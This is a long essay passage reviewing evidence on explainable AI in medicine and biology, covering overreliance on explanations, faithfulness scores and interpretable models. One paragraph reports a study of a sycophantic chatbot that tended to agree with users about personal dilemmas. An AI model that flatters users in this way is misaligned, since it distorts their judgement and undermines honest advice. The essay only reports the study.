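A white box is a model whose workings are visible. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) use the term "white-box paradox" for cases in which explanations meant to help have no effect or make decisions worse. In their study, 12 radiologists each read 240 knee MRIs, and 44 cardiology residents and specialists each read 20 ECGs. The AI was simulated and gave the right advice in 80 per cent of the MRI cases and 70 per cent of the ECG cases. The explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps for the MRIs and short texts for the ECGs.

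The table gives the percentage of correct final diagnoses. For half of the cases, each radiologist committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and for the other half they saw the advice from the start. Each ECG reader used only one of these two orders.

| Readers | Own diagnosis first, advice only | Own diagnosis first, advice and explanation | Advice first, no explanation | Advice first, with explanation |
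|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, less expert | 84 | 73 | 81 | 83 |
| MRI, more expert | 85 | 80 | 85 | 86 |
| ECG, novices | 63 | 67 | 83 | 82 |
| ECG, experts | 68 | 69 | 82 | 82 |

The fall from 84 to 73 per cent comes from only four radiologists. Overall, explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in either study (p = 0.095 for MRI and 0.081 for ECG).

The evidence for overreliance is a little stronger. Cabitza and colleagues looked at cases in which a reader's first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, and calculated

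share kept = right diagnoses kept / (right diagnoses kept + right diagnoses abandoned)

In both studies, when readers made their own diagnosis first, explanations made them significantly more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. The ECG readers also became more willing to replace their own wrong answers with right ones from the AI. They followed the AI more often whether or not it was right, which may be why their accuracy barely changed.

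The explanation may not have caused all of this change. The ECG readers who diagnosed first could revise their answer after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and again after seeing the explanation. Some may have changed their answer only because they had another chance to. Comparing them with a group that got the second chance to revise but no explanation would have settled this.

In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) asked the same ECG readers to rate how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was. The readers believed that the AI had generated the explanations, but a cardiologist had written them and had made 40 per cent of them wrong or not fully relevant. The readers rated the wrong explanations about as highly as the right ones (p = 0.79). The explanations could not have been faithful to any model, because no model had produced them, and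 the readers apparently couldn't tell which ones were also wrong about the heart.

Readers who gave the explanations high ratings also tended to trust the AI more at the end (a correlation of 0.71), while trust at the start was only weakly related to the ratings (0.27). Cabitza and colleagues conclude that explanations influence trust. But trust could also have influenced the ratings, since a reader who came to like the AI during the test may have rated its explanations more generously. The AI was also more accurate than the average reader, so some extra trust was justified. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's advice, and call for a test with placebo explanations.

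### What a label can do

The name is harder to study because experiments usually introduce it together with an explanation. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. On average, they rated their trust at 7.3 for a black-box AI, 8.4 for their own manual scoring and 8.8 for a transparent AI. The study takes these ratings as a strong indication of misplaced trust, but the ratings alone can't show that, because the transparent AI might have deserved its higher rating. In a written comment, one participant called the two versions "the blackbox" and "the whitebox". If the others also thought of them this way, part of the 1.5-point gap between the two AIs may come from the names.

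*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the label on a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. People discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them, and some saw a label warning of this tendency or its effects. The warnings slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot's moral judgement, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A flattering label might likewise change what experts say about a model more than what they do with it. But these conversations were about private life, and a warning may work differently from praise.

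The word "explainable" does not reliably distinguish better models from worse ones, so it is not a good reason for an expert to trust a model more, and a buyer learns very little from it. A developer can run SHAP on almost any model, including one that relies on a shortcut. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a review of 34 systems called explainable, in which most offered only shallow explanations and few let users explore the system interactively.

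Afroogh and colleagues also trace the field's growth to a 2016 research programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency. They say the programme's central objective was user trust. If that is the goal, a developer can count any rise in trust as a success, even when the trust is unwarranted.

### Why people might trust too much

Data scientists are the closest group in these studies to the bioinformaticians who explain gene-based models. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 of them use charts to examine a model that predicts whether a person has a high income. The team had planted faults in the data. For example, it had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four noticed. One who accepted the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

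The team then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts did matter to them. But they rated the model as ready for deployment about as often as the others. Across all groups, only about a third rated its readiness as neutral or low. The survey had no group without charts, so it cannot show how much the charts added.

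Researchers have suggested several reasons for such behaviour. One is that people may take an explanation as a sign of competence, because they assume that a system able to give reasons must be good at its task. In the study of Bayesian optimisation, explanations raised ratings of the system's reliability and competence, but the researchers did not test whether those ratings led people to follow wrong advice.

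A feeling of understanding is another candidate. This fits the nutrition study, where most people felt they understood the algorithm after reading a placebo. The 11 data scientists were also confident that they understood the charts (5.6 out of 7 on average), but in the survey fewer than 6 per cent could accurately say what the scores on them meant. Two results count against it. In the optimisation study, trust rose but ratings of understanding and predictability did not. And once Kaur and colleagues had allowed for other factors in the survey, people who found the explanations reasonable were readier to deploy the model, but those who felt they understood the charts were not clearly readier.

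People may also check less because they assume somebody else has checked. One data scientist said of SHAP, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right." Another didn't fully grasp the values but assumed the tool showed them for a reason. These remarks suggest that a good reputation can replace scrutiny, but the study did not vary the tool's reputation to test this.

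The name alone could affect experts by making the model seem more competent or by leading them to check its outputs less. It is less likely to give them a feeling of understanding, because they have not yet seen an explanation. Researchers could test for reduced checking by recording what experts in the name-only group do before they accept an output, such as whether biologists open the raw expression data or run the model on samples from another hospital. If they do so less often when the model is called explainable, the name has weakened the checking that explanations were supposed to support.

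## Would reporting faithfulness with every explanation calibrate trust?

The fourth premise of the control argument is that the expert knows when an explanation misrepresents the model, but she can't tell this by looking at a heatmap. Reporting a faithfulness score with every explanation might help. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, call for simple faithfulness metrics that end users can interpret. The hope is that trust would then be calibrated, meaning that experts would trust the model more in cases where it is more likely to be right.

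### What to report, and to whom

The proposal is vague until someone chooses a metric. Han and colleagues use one they call the F-score, which treats the explanation as a surrogate model. To calculate it, they slightly alter copies of the patient's data and measure how often the surrogate's output matches or comes close to the real model's. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is easy to understand. But in the bail experiment in the previous section, explanations that hid the model's use of race still matched more than 97 per cent of its outputs, so they might well have earned high F-scores.

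A deletion test is less vulnerable to this problem, because removing genes that the model doesn't use leaves its output unchanged. Readers need a comparison to interpret the result. For one patient, the software might report that removing the ten top-ranked genes lowered the model's score from 0.91 to 0.42, while removing ten random genes lowered it to 0.88 on average. For a heatmap, the comparison should use random patches of similar size, not scattered dots.

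The score should also measure how faithful the explanation is for the patient on the screen, because a method's average faithfulness is a poor guide to any one case. The average can still help a laboratory choose a method, and it is useful to an auditor. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar on evaluating explanations, list fidelity among the most important metrics for auditing a system.

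Under the full proposal, the software removes the inputs that each patient's explanation ranks highest, compares the effect with that of removing random inputs, and shows the result to the expert who reviews the prediction. The developer decides how many inputs to remove and what replaces them before seeing any scores. A short note explains that the explanation is worth reading if removing its top inputs has a clearly larger effect than removing random ones, that the expert should disregard it if not, and that neither result shows whether the prediction is right. The developer also publishes the method's average score, the spread between patients, and separate results for wrong predictions.

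### What reporting guidelines cover

Medical journals already use checklists for articles about AI. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. It defines evaluating a model as estimating its discrimination (how well it separates patients with the outcome from those without), its calibration (whether predicted risks match what happens) and its clinical utility. By that definition, a laboratory can fully evaluate a model without testing its explanations. The statement's glossary has no entry for explanations or faithfulness.

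DECIDE-AI is a checklist for early clinical studies of decision-support systems. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped develop it, and it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has researchers describe the system's intended users and its planned place in patients' care. Faithfulness isn't one of these four concerns, although it would fit under human factors.

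*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for full clinical trials that covers the interaction between clinicians and the AI, the skills users need, and the analysis of errors. A trial report could cover all three thoroughly even if nobody had checked the AI's explanation against the model.

These guidelines are also for people who write articles. Even if they all required faithfulness results, a pathologist would find those results in a journal, not beside the heatmap she was reading. The guidelines could therefore support only the part of the proposal that concerns the method.

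### A thousand predictions

An invented example shows how a faithfulness score could help the expert. A model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 200 are wrong, and half of the explanations are faithful for both right and wrong predictions. Faithful explanations often reveal that the model relied on a bad reason, so the expert finds them implausible for 60 per cent of the wrong predictions and 10 per cent of the right ones. Unfaithful explanations don't reflect what the model did, so she finds them implausible 20 per cent of the time whether the prediction is right or wrong.

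| Explanation | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Faithful and implausible | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Unfaithful and plausible | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| Unfaithful and implausible | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Without a faithfulness score, the expert can sort the predictions only by whether their explanations are plausible. Predictions with plausible explanations are right 85 per cent of the time (680 of 800), and those with implausible explanations are right 60 per cent of the time (120 of 200). With a score, she can also sort them by faithfulness. Predictions with plausible explanations are right 90 per cent of the time if the explanation is faithful, and 80 per cent of the time, which is the base rate, if it isn't. The difference is much larger for implausible explanations, where the prediction is right 40 per cent of the time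 if the explanation is faithful and 80 per cent if it isn't.

How much a faithfulness score helps depends on how many predictions she has time to recheck by other means, such as a laboratory test. If she can recheck 100, then without the score she picks them from the 200 with implausible explanations and finds about 40 errors. With the score, she picks the 100 whose explanations are both faithful and implausible, and finds 60. If she can recheck 200, she finds 80 errors either way. Without the score, she rechecks every prediction with an implausible explanation. With it, she starts with the same 100 as before, and the best remaining choices are predictions with unfaithful explanations, of which one in five is wrong.

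A real metric will misclassify some explanations. If it mislabels a fifth of the faithful ones and a fifth of the unfaithful ones, she will find 52 errors in her 100 rechecks, which is worse than 60 but better than 40.

On its own, the faithfulness score cannot help her decide when to believe a prediction, because 80 per cent of the predictions are right both when the explanation is faithful and when it is not. It does help her decide when to heed the explanation. *Faithful to What?* (2025) illustrates the difference between matching a model and predicting the data correctly. In its experiments, simple linear formulas sometimes matched a neural network's outputs closely but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

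The benefit also depends on the second premise, that the expert can recognise a bad reason. If a network responds to the stain, a faithful heatmap may still mark the tumour, and a high faithfulness score would then strengthen the expert's mistaken belief that the network's reason is good. If faithful explanations looked implausible equally often for right and wrong predictions, the score would not help the expert judge which predictions to trust.

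### Doctors and students with an F-score

Han and colleagues showed F-scores to 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. The participants imagined advising an organisation on which image classifiers to recommend. They classified each image themselves, then saw a heatmap with an F-score and chose one of five answers from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (+2). The F-scores were either extremely low (around 0.05) or extremely high (around 0.95). The heatmap marked either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image.

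One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors knew how to do and the students didn't. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the team taught only the students, so that they had the expertise this time. The table shows how much the average answer changed when only the heatmap or only the F-score differed. Asterisks mark the changes that remained significant after correction for 36 tests.

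| Participants and task | Plausible instead of implausible map, high F-score | Plausible instead of implausible map, low F-score | High instead of low F-score, plausible map | High instead of low F-score, implausible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | +1.81* | +1.11* | +0.82 | +0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | +0.23 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
| Students taught about butterflies | +1.50* | +1.05* | +0.50 | +0.05 |
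| Doctors not taught about butterflies | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80* |

Participants who knew the subject followed the heatmap, and one doctor wrote that the heatmaps were "more important than any F value stats". The evidence is thinner for Han and colleagues' other conclusion, that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. The students' answers on X-rays changed only slightly with the F-score, and neither change was significant. The score had a significant effect only when doctors judged butterflies, which they knew nothing about.

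On X-rays, the doctors gave a heatmap somewhat less weight when its F-score was low. A plausible heatmap raised trust in a model by 1.81 points when the score was high and by 1.11 when it was low. In the example of the thousand predictions, however, an unfaithful heatmap deserves no weight. A high score should also make an expert more suspicious of a model with an implausible heatmap, since it confirms that the model is using the wrong part of the image. Trust did not fall in that situation in any of the four rows.

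Han and colleagues write that laypeople "correctly focus" on faithfulness, and it is sensible to check that an explanation is faithful before interpreting it. But a doctor who can't tell a male butterfly from a female one can't interpret the heatmap either, so even if a high F-score shows her that the explanation is accurate, it gives her no reason to recommend the model.

The models did not exist. The team drew the heatmaps by hand to make them clearly plausible or implausible, and told participants that every model was 97 per cent accurate. Each combination of heatmap and score appeared on only one image per task, so a peculiarity of that image could have affected the answers. Because everyone saw a score with every heatmap, the study can't show whether reporting scores improves trust, only how people responded to high and low scores. Participants were also asked to recommend or reject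 a model, not to accept or reject a diagnosis.

### Faithful explanations without a score

Experts wouldn't need a reported faithfulness score if they could tell for themselves when an explanation is unfaithful, but researchers have rarely tested whether they can. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of experiments on trust, found that almost none of them examined the effect of faithfulness.

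*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports a study of 327 members of the public, of whom 286 gave valid answers. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or harmless, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's help. Some saw four highlighted words that had influenced the classifier, some saw four random words, and some saw no explanation. Nobody saw a faithfulness score. The study used classifiers of different accuracy and measured how often participants changed a right label to the classifier's wrong one.

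| | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, 97% accurate classifier | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Reported trust, 76% accurate classifier | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Share of chances to follow a wrong label taken, 97% accurate | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Share of chances to follow a wrong label taken, 76% accurate | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Random words lowered participants' trust when the classifier was less accurate, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong. When the classifier was more accurate, they reported the same trust in both kinds of explanation. Random words in a tweet are also much easier to recognise as nonsense than an unfaithful list of well-studied genes would be.

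The 0.36 is evidence against expecting faithfulness to protect users, because people followed the accurate classifier's rare mistakes most often when its explanations were faithful. The figure is uncertain, since each participant had only about one chance to follow a wrong label from that classifier, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous. Still, a faithful explanation can persuade users when the model is wrong, and a high faithfulness score beside it could make it more persuasive.

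The study also shows why a faithfulness score needs a random baseline. The team tested each explanation by deleting everything except the four highlighted words and running the classifier again. The 97 per cent accurate classifier gave its original label 98 per cent of the time with faithful words and 74 per cent of the time with random words. A developer who reported only "74 per cent agreement with the model" would make a random explanation sound fairly good.

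### Scores that predict whether the AI is right

The closest test of the proposal is *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged whether a vision-language model had correctly answered a question about a picture they couldn't see. Participants read the question, the answer and the model's written reasons. Blind users are often in this position, and a biologist with 5,000 expression values is in a similar one, because she can't read them as a radiologist reads an X-ray.

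He and colleagues calculated two scores for each explanation. To measure visual fidelity, they had GPT-4o turn the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and answer them. The score was the share of claims it confirmed. Contrastiveness measured how strongly the explanation supported the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. In one example, a model is given a picture of a building with a clock and wrongly answers "noon". Its explanation mentions the clock and the shadows but not the time on the clock, and it scores 0.50 for visual fidelity and 0.57 for contrastiveness.

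Thirty participants per condition judged questions from each of two collections. On one collection, participants who saw the product of the two scores were 11.1 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the explanation alone, and believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. The scores also helped more than random numbers did, so the benefit did not come just from seeing a number. The accuracy figures exclude "unsure" answers, however, so part of the gain may come from participants declining to judge difficult cases.

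This is good evidence that showing a score beside an explanation can reduce overreliance, but it isn't evidence for faithfulness scores. Visual fidelity measures whether the explanation is true of the picture, which is a form of explanation correctness. He and colleagues also favoured these scores because they tend to be higher when the answer is right, and the better a score tracked the answer's correctness, the more it helped participants. They compared only four kinds of score in that analysis, but the pattern makes sense. A faithfulness score may not track the answer's correctness at all, as in the example of the thousand predictions, so an expert has to combine it with her own judgement of the explanation for it to be useful.

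Another of their results suggests that this will be difficult. The team showed participants the same numbers labelled as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or the AI's confidence in the explanation. The label made almost no difference to what participants did. If people ignore what a number measures, they will read a faithfulness score of 0.95 as a sign that the prediction is probably right.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency among 418 members of the British public. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a saliency map, and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the training data. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so participants may also have trouble distinguishing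 a faithful explanation from a correct prediction.

Everyone in that study saw the reliability score, so it can't show whether the score helped. The introduction varied between participants. Some learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction and the map. The match between their trust in individual predictions and the model's performance differed significantly from that of participants given minimal information, but on only three of the six performance measures. The effect was small, and Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent. Showing participants examples of confident or unconfident predictions made no clear difference to trust.

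Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because they never learned which predictions were correct. A pathologist who later receives a patient's genetic test results has a better chance of learning how much to rely on a score.

### Disagreeing metrics, flattering scores and extra work

A laboratory that agreed to report faithfulness with every explanation would still have to choose among metrics that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Stumpf and colleagues note that researchers define fidelity in many ways, and one participant in their seminar had counted nearly 250 properties proposed in 160 publications for evaluating explainable AI.

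This objection is weaker than it looks, because the score doesn't have to be perfect. A metric that mislabels one explanation in five still helped the expert in the example. Which explanations it mislabels matters more. If co-expressed genes make a faithful list score badly, she disregards a useful explanation and is no worse off than without one, whereas an unfaithful list that scores well gives her a new reason to believe it. A developer who is unsure where to set the threshold should therefore set it high.

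A developer can also try several metrics and report only the best result. Suppose that a worthless explanation method has a 20 per cent chance of looking good on any one metric. With five independent metrics, it will look good on at least one 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The proposal prevents this selective reporting by fixing the metric and its settings in advance, provided that a journal or regulator can check them. A developer could still adjust the explanations to score well, for example by smoothing a heatmap, so someone else should repeat the test on data the developer hasn't seen.

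The most serious danger is that experts read the number as approval of the prediction. The relabelling result and the butterfly answers both suggest that this could happen, and a note on the screen may not prevent it. One alternative is to show a plain warning when an explanation fails the test and no score when it passes, so that users have no high score, such as 0.95, to misread. Users might still be reassured by the absence of a warning, although probably less strongly. Words may also work better than numbers. In the experiment by He and colleagues, descriptions of which claims the software had confirmed worked about as well as the visual fidelity score or slightly better, but for contrastiveness, descriptions worked worse than numbers.

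Reading a score also takes time. At five seconds each, an expert needs 83 minutes to read 1,000 scores. If half the explanations are unfaithful and each takes 20 seconds to read, skipping those frees 167 minutes, more than she spent on the scores. She gains no time if at least three quarters of the explanations are faithful, or if she reads the unfaithful ones anyway. The scores also take computing time. Comparing the top genes with 100 random sets means running the model about 100 extra times per patient, which is trivial for a small gene-expression classifier but may be impractical for a model that processes whole tissue slides.

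### A trial that would decide the matter

No experiment seems to have shown biomedical experts the same explanations with and without a faithfulness score. Stumpf and colleagues outline a trial of explanations that comes close, but it has no group that sees a faithfulness score. In their example, nurses decide which patient should get a free intensive-care bed, first alone and then with advice from an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. Only some of the nurses see an explanation, and the researchers report the results separately for right and wrong advice.

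A version for biologists could use the thousand-prediction example on a smaller scale. Each participant would review 50 tumour samples that a classifier has assigned to a subtype, ten of them wrongly. The explanations would be faithful for half of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones. The researchers would need to know which explanations were faithful without relying on the metric they were testing. They could make some classifiers depend on the laboratory batch, then confirm this by altering the batch traces in a sample and checking that the prediction changes. A separate panel of biologists would rate how plausible each explanation looked.

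Participants would record their own judgement of each sample before seeing the classifier's, even if it was little more than a guess. They could then send five of the 50 samples for a repeat test and would have to accept the classifier's answer for the rest. The researchers would assign them at random to one of four groups:

- prediction and the model's confidence
- the same, with an explanation
- the same, with an explanation, its measured faithfulness score and the guidance note
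- the same, with an explanation and the guidance note, but with a score taken from another sample

Every group sees the model's confidence, which experts would want anyway, because a faithfulness score is worth reporting only if it adds to that information. Some of the doctors in the study by Han and colleagues asked to see the model's confidence. The borrowed scores test whether the information in a faithfulness score matters or only the presence of a number. The researchers would have to tell the participants who saw borrowed scores afterwards that those scores were false.

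The main result would be the share of repeat tests that found an error. In the example, a perfect score raised this share from 40 to 60 per cent. A real score would raise it less. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent, each group would need about 390 repeat tests, or 78 biologists with five tests each. The four groups would need just over 300 biologists in total, and somewhat more because one person's choices tend to be similar. That is a large sample, but the JAMA experiment on biased heatmaps recruited 457 clinicians.

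Reporting faithfulness would pass this test if biologists given measured scores found more errors than both those given only an explanation and those given borrowed scores. The samples they chose to retest would also show how they had interpreted the scores. A biologist who understood them would retest predictions with high scores and implausible explanations. One who took a high score to mean that the prediction was right would retest those with low scores, where only one in five is wrong in this design, the same rate as in samples picked at random.

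## Other ways to keep the expert's judgement independent

Even with a faithfulness score, the expert must still interpret the explanation and decide what it implies about the prediction. Other remedies reduce or change this task. Developers can test a model more thoroughly and leave out the explanations, or build a model simple enough for the expert to understand directly. Hospitals and laboratories can also change when and how the expert sees the output.

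### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Some researchers want to treat medical AI the same way. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to this and six other criticisms of explainable AI in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

One criticism comes from a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. As Cinà and colleagues summarise it, explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but not make decisions about a single patient. Users often can't tell whether the explanation of one case is sensible, so they rely on unsupported intuition.

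If explanations can't show whether a single decision is sound, models have to be judged by testing. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* argues that trust should rest on validation and on impact studies, which measure how using a model affects medical decisions. It also warns that a doctor may wrongly dismiss a good model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. Ghassemi had taken a similar position in a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, where she said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it learned from a different population. She also wanted explanations, but for auditing models.

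Validation adds little to the expert's work during a consultation, because other people have done it beforehand. But it measures only the model's average performance. A test on 384 patients can estimate an accuracy of 80 per cent to within 4 points either way. If one in twenty of those patients has a rare subtype, the estimate for that subtype rests on only about 19 patients and could be off by about 18 points.

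Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace validation, but they see no need to choose between the two. They point out that clinical trials often include unrepresentative patients and go out of date, and that a model can become unreliable when its input data change. If clinicians merely apply whatever a trial has proved effective, they can no longer question the model's output. Cinà and colleagues call this a loss of control, which validation alone cannot prevent.

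They also argue that explanations can help doctors check predictions for single patients if the inputs have clear meanings. A doctor can judge whether it makes sense for a prediction to depend on blood glucose or body mass index. If the reasons look strange, the doctor can report them and expose a fault that the trial missed. Heatmaps are harder to judge, because when one marks a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in that part of the image.

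Their point about change after a trial is good, but a hospital can also detect a failing model by comparing its predictions with later biopsy results. Explanations would be more useful where the true outcome takes years to appear. A clear name doesn't make an attribution faithful. For example, different explanations of the predictions for hospital-ward patients almost never had the same top three factors.

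Cinà and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims for explainable AI. Their 2022 preprint, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, called it "our main tool against loss of control", which became "a useful tool" in the published article. The preprint also said that developers discard "the vast majority of models" before testing because explanations show they are clinically implausible. The published article says only that this may happen.

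Cinà and colleagues want thorough evaluation by default and Ghassemi wants explanations for audits, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They differ on whether a doctor should see an explanation when deciding about an individual patient, which experiments can settle. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same, and measuring how many errors they detect, how long they take and how much work it is. So far, such experiments with clinicians have not shown that explanations reliably help them reject wrong advice, so on present evidence a hospital with a limited budget should fund validation first.

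### A second cohort and a switched-off gene

A researcher looking for disease genes may not learn which genes matter even from a perfectly tested classifier. *Explainable AI in healthcare* argues that explanation methods can describe how a model works but are limited in what they can reveal about the underlying biology. The researcher therefore needs evidence from outside the model to judge whether a gene on its list is worth pursuing.

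An independent cohort is a group of patients from elsewhere whose data were not used in training. Testing a model on one shows whether its predictions still hold when the hospital, equipment and patients are different. This kind of test would have revealed the problem with the COVID-19 networks that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain, even without a heatmap.

A cohort can't show that a gene causes a disease. The gene in the earlier example predicted the disease only because it responded to inflammation. At a second hospital where inflammation works in the same way, the researcher would find the same association and might take it as confirmation.

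She would discover her mistake through a laboratory perturbation, in which she switches the gene off in some cells or animals, leaves others alone, and compares what happens. Inflammation can't account for a difference between the groups because she chose where to switch the gene off, and in this example she would find no difference.

HDL cholesterol is a well-known case of the same kind in medicine. In many cohorts, people with higher HDL levels have fewer heart attacks, but drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent them. A company that trained a model on those cohorts could have obtained a faithful and plausible explanation and a successful validation, and still have developed a useless drug.

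Perturbation experiments also have limits, because cells in a dish lack most of what surrounds them in a patient. An effect in the dish doesn't show that the gene predicts anything in a clinic, and a gene that merely responds to inflammation may still make a good diagnostic marker. Perturbation is therefore more useful for developing a drug than for developing a diagnostic test, where the cohort matters more.

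Both tests require far more work than reading a list of genes, and a perturbation may take months. But their results don't depend on whether the explanation was faithful. If the list misrepresents the model, the researcher may waste an experiment on an irrelevant gene, but she will learn from the result that it is irrelevant.

### Models that people can read

An interpretable model avoids the question of faithfulness because the model is its own explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use such models for decisions with serious consequences. She writes that an explanation can never match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and users don't know which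 ones.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 factors to predict for American courts whether someone will be arrested again. A model of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

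To find rules like these, a program looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ · size

where size is the number of conditions in the model and λ sets the price of each condition. Suppose that a rule with three gene conditions misclassifies 15 per cent of tumours and a rule with eight misclassifies 12 per cent. With λ at 0.01, the short rule scores 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18 and the long one 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, so the program chooses the short one. If λ is 0.005, the scores are 0.165 and 0.16, and it chooses the long one. The developer has to decide how much accuracy a shorter rule is worth.

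Rudin admits that interpretable models take effort to build. The search is computationally hard, a subject expert has to define what counts as interpretable, and many organisations have nobody with the training. She thinks this effort is still a smaller burden than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. She also found an unexpected benefit when predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance on the same data, but because her team could interpret the results, they corrected the data, which improved the predictions much more.

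Her argument fits blood tests and patient records better than tissue slides. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, though she believes developers can build in some of it without losing accuracy. Gene expression falls in between. Each input has a name, but when twenty genes rise and fall together, a short rule may include any one of them. A biologist who sees which gene the rule uses may then wrongly think it is more important than the other nineteen.

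Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Biomedical journals could adopt the milder rule now. It would add no work for the expert, and she would see how much accuracy, if any, she gains from a model she can't interpret.

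A faithful explanation of a model is not necessarily useful to the person reading it. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, note that interpretable models are faithful by design, but conclude that the benefits of explainability still need to be proven in practice. Rudin is more confident. She mentions a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, and writes that with an interpretable model "this issue would never have gone unnoticed".

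### Errors in plain sight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people do notice by asking 3,800 members of the public to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some people saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, but both versions gave nearly the same predictions.

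People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version as a black box followed theirs. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had followed the predictions. The team also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the formula gave an absurdly high price.

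| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people correct the visible formula less often or by less than the hidden one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American ones | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No detectable difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction | Yes |
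| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartments | No detectable difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because the difference disappeared when a message drew attention to the odd combination of rooms. But the message also asked people to take the unusual layout into account, so some may have lowered their estimates just because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

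The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and they could have recognised the formula's flaw with common sense. A biologist reading a three-gene rule could make the same mistake for a subtler reason. The rule may misclassify a tumour sample that contains mostly healthy tissue, and she may be too busy checking the three genes to look at the sample's quality. Software that flags unusual samples would help her, but it would have to detect them first. The researchers in this experiment already knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them.

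The researchers could pick apartments that the model would get wrong because they had read its formula and seen the price it assigned to a bathroom. They write that finding such cases with a black box would have been harder. A readable model is therefore valuable to a developer searching for faults, even if it distracts a user deciding a case. Rudin may be right that interpretable models make errors easier to find, if someone has the time and a reason to look.

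### Making people think first

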